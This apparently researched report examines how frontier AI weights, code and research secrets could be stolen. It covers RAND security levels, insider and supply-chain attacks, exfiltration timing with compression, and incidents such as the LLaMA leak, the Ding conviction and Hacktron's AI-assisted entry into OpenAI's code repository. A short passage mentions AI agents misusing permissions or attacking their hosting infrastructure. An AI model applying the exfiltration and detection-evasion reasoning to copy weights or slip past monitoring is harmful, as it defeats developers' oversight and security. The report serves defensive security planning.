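# Theft of AI model weights and code: effects on competition and safety, and how likely it is

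## What an AI company has that is worth stealing

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep most of what they make on computers they control. Customers send questions and get answers, but never receive the model that produces the answers. An intruder could take the model, the software that trained it, the research behind it, the data, and whatever the company has discovered by using it. The intruder might work for a rival company, a criminal group or a foreign government. The intruder might also be an insider, meaning an employee, contractor or supplier with legitimate access.

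That possibility raises three questions: how a theft would affect competition between companies and between countries, what would happen to the safeguards that keep people from using a model for harm (trained refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring), and how likely a major theft is in the next few years. The answers depend a good deal on which asset the thief takes.

### Weights, training and inference

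A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing nodes, each connected to many nodes in the next layer. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one node affects the other. Software sets the weights automatically in a process called training. It gives the network an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, compares the network's prediction with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been closer. It repeats this with billions or trillions of examples.

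The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, divides model development into stages. Pre-training gives the model its general knowledge and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less computing but much more human labour. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a small amount of data to change its behaviour. A developer can fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone else who has the weights can fine-tune it again.

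Inference means running a trained model to get answers. The computer uses the weights to process the user's question but doesn't change them. Inference is vastly cheaper than training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, says GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost a reported $78 million to train and less than half a cent to run for a thousand tokens (fragments of words), or about 750 words. At those prices, the cost of the training run would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of answers. Training has since become more expensive. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive training run up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's.

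Weights are an attractive target because using them takes much less than producing them. A rival needs chips, data and methods to train a model from scratch. According to RAND, it can run a stolen one with only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network before training starts. It might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

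The final training run is also only part of what a model costs to develop. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only some $500 million went on the final runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12% of this spending. Budgets have grown a great deal since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, though that presumably covers serving customers as well as research. Given this spending, it is believable that model weights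 now represent billions of dollars of research and development, as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities*. They also call weights priority targets for state intelligence services.

### How large the file is

For all that expense, the product is a file, or a set of files, and its size is easy to work out:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

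Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and nearly all of them are weights. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes if each parameter is stored in 16 bits (2 bytes). Engineers often round the numbers to fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but lowers its quality somewhat. At 8 bits, the same model takes up 1 terabyte, and this smaller version may well be good enough for a thief.

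Estimates of how many parameters the best closed models have are guesswork. In one published attempt, described by the analyst Alan D. Thompson, Bojie Li of the company Pine AI tested how many facts a model could recall and compared its score with those of 89 open-weight models of known size (open-weight means anyone can download the weights). For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, this method gave 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. At 16 bits each, they would fill a file of about 19 terabytes, with a range of 6 to 57. Only the order of magnitude matters here, and the estimate is precise enough to suggest a file of terabytes or tens of terabytes.

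Two terabytes fit on a portable drive. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours, and sending 19 terabytes takes nearly two days. That is slow enough to give a watchful defender a chance to notice, which is why RAND counts the size of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) as a help to the defence. But copying leaves the original in place, so a company could have its weights stolen and keep serving customers without any sign of the theft.

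A drive can store the stolen copy, but running it requires loading the weights into the memory of the chips that do the computing. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model fills 25 of them, and the computation itself needs more. A hobbyist couldn't afford that many chips, but a mid-sized company easily could.

### Research secrets, code, data and discoveries

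Research secrets are the unpublished methods, results and know-how for training better models, whether written down or not. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts the techniques by when they apply. Some, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data, improve the training itself. Others improve a model after pre-training, and others make it run faster or answer better once it is in use. Across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better methods together halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

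A secret of this kind can be very small. Experts at a workshop told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's leading models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Many people also need to know such secrets to do their jobs. Partly for these reasons, RAND built its scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, around the weights, which a company can at least keep on a few guarded servers.

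Whether the secrets are worth more than the weights depends on the thief. Stolen weights provide a working model immediately, but that one model becomes outdated, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make it more helpful. Someone who stole this technique before it was published would not have gained a working model, but with chips, data and capable engineers they could have made each of their own models much more usable. A thief without those resources could perhaps sell the secret to someone who had them.

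Denain and Wu's figures support the same conclusion. If a leading company uses nine-tenths of its research computing to find out what works, a rival that already knows what works can skip much of that spending. But their evidence that this happens in practice is thin. Companies that trail the leaders can pick up ideas from publications and rumours, so we would expect them to spend a larger share on final training runs than the leaders do. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share looked much like OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

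Code overlaps with research secrets, because a training recipe usually exists as a program as well as an idea. Training code spreads a run across thousands of chips and keeps it going when some of them fail. Serving code runs the finished model for many customers at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention training systems of tens of thousands of lines. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines take up 2 megabytes, a millionth of the size of a 2-terabyte model. Limits on how much data can leave a building therefore do little to protect code.

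Training data is bulkier, and RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training set ran to more than 10 terabytes. It is also mostly less exclusive, since RAND points out that developers often collect it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. The parts that would be hard to replace come from the company's own work in filtering and labelling data, collecting human ratings, and generating examples with its own models.

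Companies also hold models that they have released to only a few users or not at all. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from wide release and used it with partners to find and fix security flaws in software. This work also produces lists of newly found flaws, which a thief could use to break into other people's systems until the software's makers fix them. Attackers prize flaws that defenders do not yet know about, called zero-days, and an AI company may now have many on file.

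Stolen weights lose value as free alternatives improve, which makes their loss of value easier to judge than that of other stolen assets. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model in October 2026 six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A thief still using last year's model may therefore be paying several times what a newer one of equal ability would cost to run. The other assets have no comparable measure, so the table's estimates of how quickly they lose value are rougher.

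| Asset | What the thief can do at once | What it still needs | How fast the asset loses value | Whether the owner can replace or revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a released closed model | Run the model privately and fine-tune it | Chips for inference; the architecture | Over months, as open-weight models catch up | Cannot recall it; can only train a better one |
| Weights of an unreleased model | The same, with abilities the public does not yet have | The same | Over months, but from a longer lead | Cannot recall it; releasing the model sooner would narrow the thief's lead |
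| Training and serving code | Read the methods; look for security holes | Chips, data, and engineers to adapt the code | Gradually, as the owner rewrites it | Can close the holes and change any passwords in the code; cannot take back the methods |
| Research secrets | Plan its own next model around them | Chips for training, data, skilled researchers | In weeks for some, years for others | No |
| Training data | Study it, or start training on it if it has the chips | Chips for training; good methods | Slowly for general text, faster for examples written by older models | Can gather more; cannot recall the copy |
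| Discoveries made with the models | Use them, for instance to break into a system with an unrepaired flaw | Often very little | At a stroke, once someone repairs the flaw or publishes the result | Partly: a repaired flaw is worth little to the thief |

### Theft, distillation, unauthorised use and open release

News reports often use the word "stolen" for very different events. When weights are stolen, the file leaves the owner's systems and the thief has a copy of the model itself, with all its abilities, which no one can switch off from outside.

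Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. It doesn't require this kind of break-in, since anyone who can query the teacher can try it without taking its weights. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones, while companies have accused rivals of collecting millions. The student is a new network with its own weights, and it may match the teacher at some tasks and fall well short at others. Its developer still has to own or download a base model to start from.

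Unauthorised use means running somebody else's model without permission, commonly with a stolen password or API key, the string of characters by which a program identifies its account to the service. The intruder gets answers at the account holder's expense. But the model goes on running on the company's machines, behind the company's filters and in view of its monitoring. Once the company cancels the key, the intruder has nothing left except the answers already collected. (Someone could use those for distillation, which is one reason the two get confused.)

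In an open release, the developer chooses to publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Most such models are open-weight rather than fully open source, because their developers withhold the training code and data. Like a theft, an open release cannot be undone. Bengio and colleagues note that websites can take a model down, but copies survive on other people's machines. A published model is available to everyone, whereas a stolen one goes at first to a single holder. A developer that plans to publish a model also has the chance to test what people could do with it and to remove dangerous material from the training data beforehand. The developer of a stolen model may have relied on filters and monitoring that were not part of the stolen file.

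Open release also limits what a theft is worth, because a thief gains little from a model that is no better than one anybody can download. The value of stealing a closed model therefore lies in its lead over open models. According to Epoch AI's October measurement, that lead was a little over half a year in cyber capabilities.

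## How weights and code could be taken

Much of the vocabulary for discussing how model weights could be stolen comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. They interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and identified 38 "attack vectors". These range from guessing a password to sending in soldiers. The team cited real uses of most of these methods, though usually not against an AI company.

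An attack vector is normally one step in a longer operation. An attacker might use a stolen password to enter an internal network, then exploit a software flaw there to reach the weights. Two of the 38 vectors, distillation and a related attempt to calculate the weights from a model's answers, need no break-in. The rest go through a company's accounts, software, staff, suppliers or buildings.

### Attackers and security levels

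RAND divides attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the people, time and money behind an operation. It defines each security level by the class of attacker it should stop.

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Who this includes | Security level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
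| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic efforts by professionals |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops criminal syndicates and insiders |
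| OC4 | A hundred specialists, for a year, with a state's infrastructure and legal cover | Up to $10 million | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4: likely stops most of these standard operations |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists, for years, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5: could plausibly stop most of these top-priority operations |

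An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 one. States can do more than these budgets suggest, because they can reuse software flaws, listening posts and trained agents they already have at little extra cost. RAND estimates that the most capable states can carry out more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Whether a company needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends on whether its model is among the few things a state wants most.

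Each level also has a benchmark, which lists the measures a company would probably need to reach it, including all those listed for lower levels. But the level is defined by which attackers a company can keep out, so a company that adopted every measure on the SL3 list and still couldn't keep out a criminal syndicate wouldn't be at SL3.

The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require. They disagreed so widely about the top two levels that we should read those benchmarks as informed guesses. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND itself thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a capable and determined state.

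Other organisations have since taken up the levels. More than 50 people, including decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, are working on a standard for SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The US standards agency NIST (2026) scheduled talks on SL5 data centres and on a "RAND SL3 Standard" for a July workshop. NIST has also published a draft analysis of threats and gaps in AI data-centre security, which the law firm Wiley describes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

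### Accounts and software flaws

The cheapest way in is to log on as somebody who has permission. Attackers send messages that trick employees into revealing their passwords, which even an amateur can do in bulk. RAND cites a criminal service that reportedly offered this for $400 a month, including a way round common forms of two-step login. Attackers often don't need to trick anyone, because programmers leave passwords in published code and administrators accidentally leave storage open to the internet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about attacks on research secrets, and the experts thought every class of attacker, including amateurs, could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

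Hardware security keys, small devices that employees use to log on, defeat most of these tricks, and RAND expects them from SL2 upwards. A company can also limit what each account can reach, so that one stolen password gives access to only a few systems. Emergency accounts are an exception. Administrators or lawyers may keep them for use in a crisis, with access to nearly everything, including the encryption keys. RAND is particularly worried about these accounts because they bypass most other defences and some of their holders know little about security.

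An intruder without a login can look for a flaw in the software instead. Once a supplier publishes a fix, the flaw is public knowledge, and people with little skill can use ready-made tools to search for machines that lack the fix. Installing updates quickly is an effective defence. The SL1 benchmark normally allows two weeks to install them.

A zero-day is a flaw that has no patch yet. When RAND wrote, individual zero-days sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. At those prices, an OC2 attacker could just about afford the cheapest, an OC3 group could buy a few, and a large state could collect dozens. Chinese law, for instance, helps the state collect them by requiring people who find a flaw to tell the state before they tell the software's maker. Zero-days also tend to stay usable for years. In an earlier RAND study, the median time between an attacker's discovery of a flaw and an outsider's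 was five years.

The number of zero-days an attacker has affects which defences work. Two independent barriers in front of the weights may stop an attacker with two zero-days, because these may not work against both barriers. An attacker with 50 will probably have one that works against each. This is why RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Companies can also let as little software as possible access the weights, because less code contains fewer flaws. This is difficult for AI companies because their tools are large, change quickly and, in RAND's judgement, are less secure than most software engineers are used to.

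These prices and ratings mostly date from before AI systems were finding software flaws in quantity, as Anthropic's Mythos has done. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. That seems right, and it would probably help criminals more than the leading states, which had plenty of zero-days already. It doesn't change the definitions of the levels, but it does change what a company must do to meet them. Measures that would have stopped ten skilled criminals in 2024 may not stop ten who have AI agents working for them. (Defenders can use the same agents to find and repair their own flaws first, so the net effect is hard to call.)

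### Insiders

Insiders don't need to break in to steal weights or code. RAND groups them with criminal syndicates in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. The SL2 benchmark therefore isn't designed to stop theft by a company's own staff, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

Some insiders act alone, out of anger or conviction. Others act for someone who has paid them, threatened them, or trained them and helped them get the job. Bribes and threats don't require a state's resources, since even a minor criminal can find out where an employee lives. Planting a candidate takes years of preparation and suits intelligence agencies, which may already have people who could pass an AI company's interviews. Employees may also not know whom they are helping. RAND points out that a foreign agent can pose as a campaigner for openness to an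 employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or as an opponent of fast AI progress to one who also opposes it. A background check that looks for foreign sympathies or money troubles would miss both employees.

The most direct defence is to let fewer people copy the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Companies can avoid much of this conflict because very few jobs require a copy of the file. They can give researchers software to run, test and fine-tune the model without handing over the weights. The SL3 benchmark adds monitoring for unusual behaviour and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. These restrictions also limit an outsider with a stolen login, who can do only what the real employee could.

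AI agents working inside a company also hold permissions, which they might misuse. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked research on AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security.

### Suppliers and data centres

An AI company depends on code, equipment and services made by others, and an attacker can get in through any of them. In 2022 a hacker group broke into Okta, which manages logins for its customers, through one of Okta's contractors, and then reached 366 companies through Okta. RAND also cites the American retailer Target, whose attackers got in through a heating and ventilation firm.

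Much AI software relies on free code that volunteers maintain, and the experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' workshop rated attacks through such code as feasible for nearly everyone. Tampering with hardware is much harder because it requires access to a factory or a delivery route. From SL3 upward, a company should keep an inventory of all the software it uses and hold its suppliers to its own security standard. At SL5, it should use only software and hardware that it makes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source.

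Cloud hosts differ from other suppliers because they hold the weights on their own machines. This is an improvement for a company with weak security, since a large cloud provider has guards and a professional security team. But the security of the weights then also depends on a second company's staff and systems. Encrypting the stored file gives only limited protection, because the computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them.

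Confidential computing addresses that gap. The processor keeps a program's data in a protected area while it runs, so that even an administrator of the machine can't read it. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next big step for protecting weights, and the SL4 benchmark includes it, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use. Two years later, the experts in Gekker and colleagues' exercise still listed it as something to do and ranked it fourth in importance. They ranked a tamper-proof hardware module to hold the weights eighth.

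Data centres for frontier AI also attract attackers because they hold expensive machines, weights, algorithms and training data in one place. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) calls this concentration of value unprecedented. Almost anybody can carry out a simple physical attack, such as talking their way past reception or leaving a rigged USB stick where an employee will plug it in. RAND counted a physical element in nearly 12% of more than 20,000 reported American data breaches. Defeating the protection built into a secure chip takes an organisation with real expertise. Usually only a state could take over a data centre by force, as when soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup.

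Guards, entry logs and searches for unauthorised devices deal with the simpler attacks. The SL4 benchmark bans devices near the machines that hold the weights, and SL5 puts the weights on a network with no outside connection, except where the company needs the weights to serve customers. Even isolated networks can leak, and one expert told RAND that automated tests on classified government networks, which should have no link to the internet, found about 300 unintended communications a year.

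All of this assumes that the thief is a foreign power working in secret. RAND acknowledges that a company is in a much weaker position if its own government is willing to use legal and physical powers against it.

Strong security in one place also doesn't make up for a weakness in another. Excellent software security won't stop a bribed engineer, or protect a copy of the weights that a researcher has forgotten on a poorly guarded server. The SL2 benchmark therefore requires companies to keep track of every copy.

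### Getting the file out

A list of customers or a set of blueprints can leave a network in seconds, and by the time anyone notices the intruder, it has gone. Terabytes of weights take longer to move, especially if the company limits how much data can leave its servers:

days needed = file size ÷ (compression × data sent per day)

Suppose the file is 1 terabyte and the intruder can send 100 gigabytes a day unnoticed. The theft takes ten days without compression, or two and a half days if the intruder can first shrink the file to a quarter of its size.

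Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could shrink the file 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, which would cut the time some thefts take from months to days. Companies already compress models, but they need the result to run quickly. A thief has to restore the copy only once, so the restoration can be slow and fairly expensive, as long as it costs much less than training a model from scratch.

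The estimate assumes that the intruder has already broken in and reached the unencrypted weights, so it leaves out everything covered above. It also assumes that the intruder can't carry a drive out and has to disguise the data as ordinary traffic, and that a partial copy is worth far less than a whole one. Finally, it assumes that the company limits outgoing traffic to what its customers need and has the same chance of detecting the theft each day.

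The evidence for the lower figure is better than for the higher one. Brown and colleagues achieved 16-fold compression on an open-weight model of 1.5 billion parameters, more than 6,000 times smaller than the estimate for GPT-5.5. Its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6%, though the numbers they give for that test work out nearer to 14-fold compression. A model of 7 billion parameters, compressed about tenfold, got less than half of the same test right, but the team put much less work into restoring it. They extrapolated the highest ratios from how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, without showing that the model would still work as well. But larger models did seem to compress more easily, so a company would be unwise to assume that a thief could compress its weights less than tenfold.

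These ratios are relative to weights stored at 16 bits each. Many companies already store them at 8 or 4 bits, so compression would shrink their files by less. If the 1-terabyte file in the example holds a trillion parameters at 8 bits each, 16-fold compression would shrink it only eightfold, to 125 gigabytes, and the theft would take a day and a quarter.

A slower theft helps the defender only if someone might notice it. If the chance of detection each day is *p*, the chance that the thief finishes undetected is (1 − *p*) raised to the number of days the theft takes. The table applies this formula to the 1-terabyte file and to a 19-terabyte file, the central estimate for GPT-5.5 at 16 bits. The two detection rates are illustrative.

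| File | Days at 100 gigabytes a day | Thief's chance of success if *p* is 5% | Thief's chance of success if *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 10 | 60% | 99% |
| 1 terabyte, compressed 4-fold | 2.5 | 88% | Over 99% |
| 19 terabytes | 190 | Under 0.01% | 83% |
| 19 terabytes, compressed 16-fold | 12 | 54% | 99% |

If the company is watchful, a thief has almost no chance of stealing the large file uncompressed and about an even chance of stealing it compressed. If the company is inattentive, neither size nor compression makes much difference. It is hard to say which column is more realistic. RAND notes that most of the long-running intrusions typical of state hackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, which points to the right-hand column, for the inattentive company, but most of those intruders weren't trying to move terabytes. Assuming a constant daily chance of detection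 may also overstate the defender's chances. A monitoring system that has missed a pattern of traffic for a month may be unable to detect that pattern, in which case waiting another month won't help.

The lowest limit a company can set depends on how much data its users need. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service gets about ten pages a day, or 5,000 words. At six bytes a word that is 30 kilobytes, so a million users need 30 gigabytes a day, and a site that serves them could run with a limit well below the 100 gigabytes in the example. A hundred million users would need 3 terabytes a day, so a large service would have to limit each group of machines separately. Those limits would have to rise as its products send images, speech and video, which require far more data than text.

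RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly painless for legitimate users, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. RAND includes it at SL4 and wants hardware to enforce it, because an intruder at that level may control the software. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further and divides an SL5 data centre into sections joined by data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Some outbound connection still has to stay open so that customers can receive their answers. Network limits also can't stop an employee from carrying out a drive.

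### Code and research secrets

By the same arithmetic, a limit on outgoing data does not protect small files. At 100 gigabytes a day, the 2 megabytes of training code from the earlier example could be sent out in under two seconds. A limit a hundred times stricter would increase that to about three minutes. If a company set the limit low enough to protect code, it could hardly send its customers any answers.

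Research secrets may leak without crossing a network. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's method to research secrets in 2026, they counted 44 attack vectors, six of them new. Several of the new ones involve no hacking: drawing facts out of an employee in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, or learning from a former employee what the company does. The 20 participating experts were more worried about spies and careless talk than about any other kind of threat. Many of the leaks they feared were accidental, such as a researcher saying too much in a conference talk.

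The best defences for weights don't carry over either, since a company can't confine ideas to a few servers. The main alternative is compartmentalisation, or dividing the research so that each person learns only the part they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a parallel set of levels for compartmentalisation. At the second level, teams informally keep sensitive work to themselves. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments. At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is a serious drawback in a field that depends on combining ideas. The company's own AI tools can undo this separation, because a coding assistant that has read all the code may repeat a restricted method to someone who shouldn't see it.

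Companies can protect their weights and their research secrets to different degrees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its research secrets at the second, because it thinks the weights are the more likely target. This may be a sensible use of money, but if the weights become hard to steal, a thief with enough chips and researchers to train a model can try to steal the research secrets instead.

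## What has been stolen or exposed so far

As of early December 2026, no company, court or government had publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a leading closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found the same as of December 2025. Other things have been stolen or exposed, including designs for an AI supercomputer, the source code of a popular product and, for about two weeks, access to a model that Anthropic had kept from wide release.

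### Weights

Two developers have lost control of weights they had shared with a limited group. One was Meta, which announced a family of language models called LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An ordinary home computer could store that. Within days, hobbyists had a smaller version running on a laptop. Meta asked websites to take copies down, to little effect. In July it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

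A model from the French company Mistral leaked in much the same way in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, and people who tried it noticed that its answers closely matched those of Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a file to the person who received it. Mistral didn't demand the copy's removal.

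Meta and Mistral had given the files to outsiders, and in each case an outsider passed them on, so neither leak required a break-in. The models weren't the best of their time, since OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two weeks after LLaMA leaked. The leading closed developers normally don't give customers a copy of the file, so customers can't leak it, but these developers do place copies with cloud hosts.

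### The Google supercomputer files

The best-documented theft from an AI developer involved no weights at all. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Prosecutors had alleged a larger haul of 105 trade secrets in more than 14,000 pages, according to The Wire China. (A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects because its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.)

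By mid-2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup. By early 2023 he was setting up his own Chinese company, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

His method took no special skill. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into the Notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when he uploaded more files during a trip to China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google found the earlier uploads only after he resigned and it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company.

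Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 and expanded the case in 2025 to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew his conduct would benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14 counts. Seven months later Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but upheld the theft convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

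Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards. The judge found this insufficient. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to give the secrets to anyone in the government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

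Ding could have received up to ten years on each theft count. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release, and almost $190,000 in restitution. Chhabria also fined him $2,500 according to Miller, or $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). Ding is appealing. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him.

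American officials had presented the case as proof that China steals AI technology. After the August ruling, it proves only that an engineer with ordinary access and no great cunning could take confidential designs from Google, which has far more security staff than most AI developers, and that Google took about 19 months from the first upload to catch him. That narrower finding may be more useful to a company planning its defences. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that Google did detect and report the theft. But Ding had made that easier by uploading more files from China and advertising his plans to investors, which a more careful thief would not have done.

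### Other losses of code and research secrets

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued one of its former engineers in August 2025. It alleges that he copied confidential files to a personal device shortly before resigning, after he had sold about $7 million of xAI shares and accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI also says that he tried to hide the copying and later admitted it. These are one side's claims in a civil case, and xAI described the files only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how much was code. A federal judge temporarily barred the engineer from working on generative AI at OpenAI. In a separate suit, xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI staff to get the company's secrets. The judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not set out facts showing misconduct by OpenAI, but allowed xAI to file a new version.

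In early 2023, an outsider broke into an internal OpenAI chat forum and gained access to research discussions. The company told its employees that April but did not inform outside authorities, according to *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024). Its executives reasoned that the hacker had not reached the systems on which OpenAI built and ran its models. The breach did not become public until July 2024, when two people described it anonymously to the New York Times. Some employees had worried that if a private individual could get in, a foreign adversary such as China could too, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*.

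The executives' reasoning holds for weights, which weren't on the forum, but it is weaker for research secrets. An idea simple enough to pick up from an overheard phone call can also leak from a forum where researchers discuss their work. Nobody outside the company knows which conversations the hacker read, so outsiders can't tell whether the breach was a minor embarrassment or the most valuable theft on public record.

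In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed some of its own code by including a debugging file in a new release of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anyone could use the file to reconstruct the program's readable source code, about half a million lines. An outside researcher spotted the file and announced it within hours, and copies spread faster than Anthropic could get them removed. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said it had exposed no customer data or passwords.

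The code was for the program that runs on a customer's computer and sends requests to the model. It did not include the weights or the software that trained them. Competitors could learn how Anthropic instructs the model, lets it use tools and keeps track of long tasks, and could see unannounced features. This would help them build a rival programming assistant but would be of little use in training a rival model.

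### A security test at OpenAI

In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron used Claude Opus 5, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to see how far they could get into OpenAI. According to The Hacker News (2026), they began with a flaw in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's public help forum, and combined it with a weakness in OpenAI's login system. This let them take over several employees' accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. From there they reached an internal code repository, less than 72 hours after they started looking.

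They proved they had access by proposing a harmless change to the code, then stopped and told OpenAI. Hacktron says OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours later. OpenAI also cancelled the affected logins, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI paid the team $6,500 and specified that the reward was for the flaw on its own side, not for what they had done to Discourse.

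Hacktron needed only three people for about three days, which is no more effort than RAND assumes for an OC2 attacker, a lone professional hacker. OpenAI's reward was less than the price of the cheapest zero-days when RAND published its report. This suggests that in the summer of 2026, a skilled attacker with modest means and a good AI model could have accessed some of OpenAI's private code.

The test is not evidence that the same attacker could have reached the weights, because the researchers didn't try, and a company may guard its weights much more closely than a code repository. Still, a hostile intruder could have used the repository to get further, by searching it for passwords or proposing a malicious change that looked harmless.

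### Use of Mythos Preview by contractors

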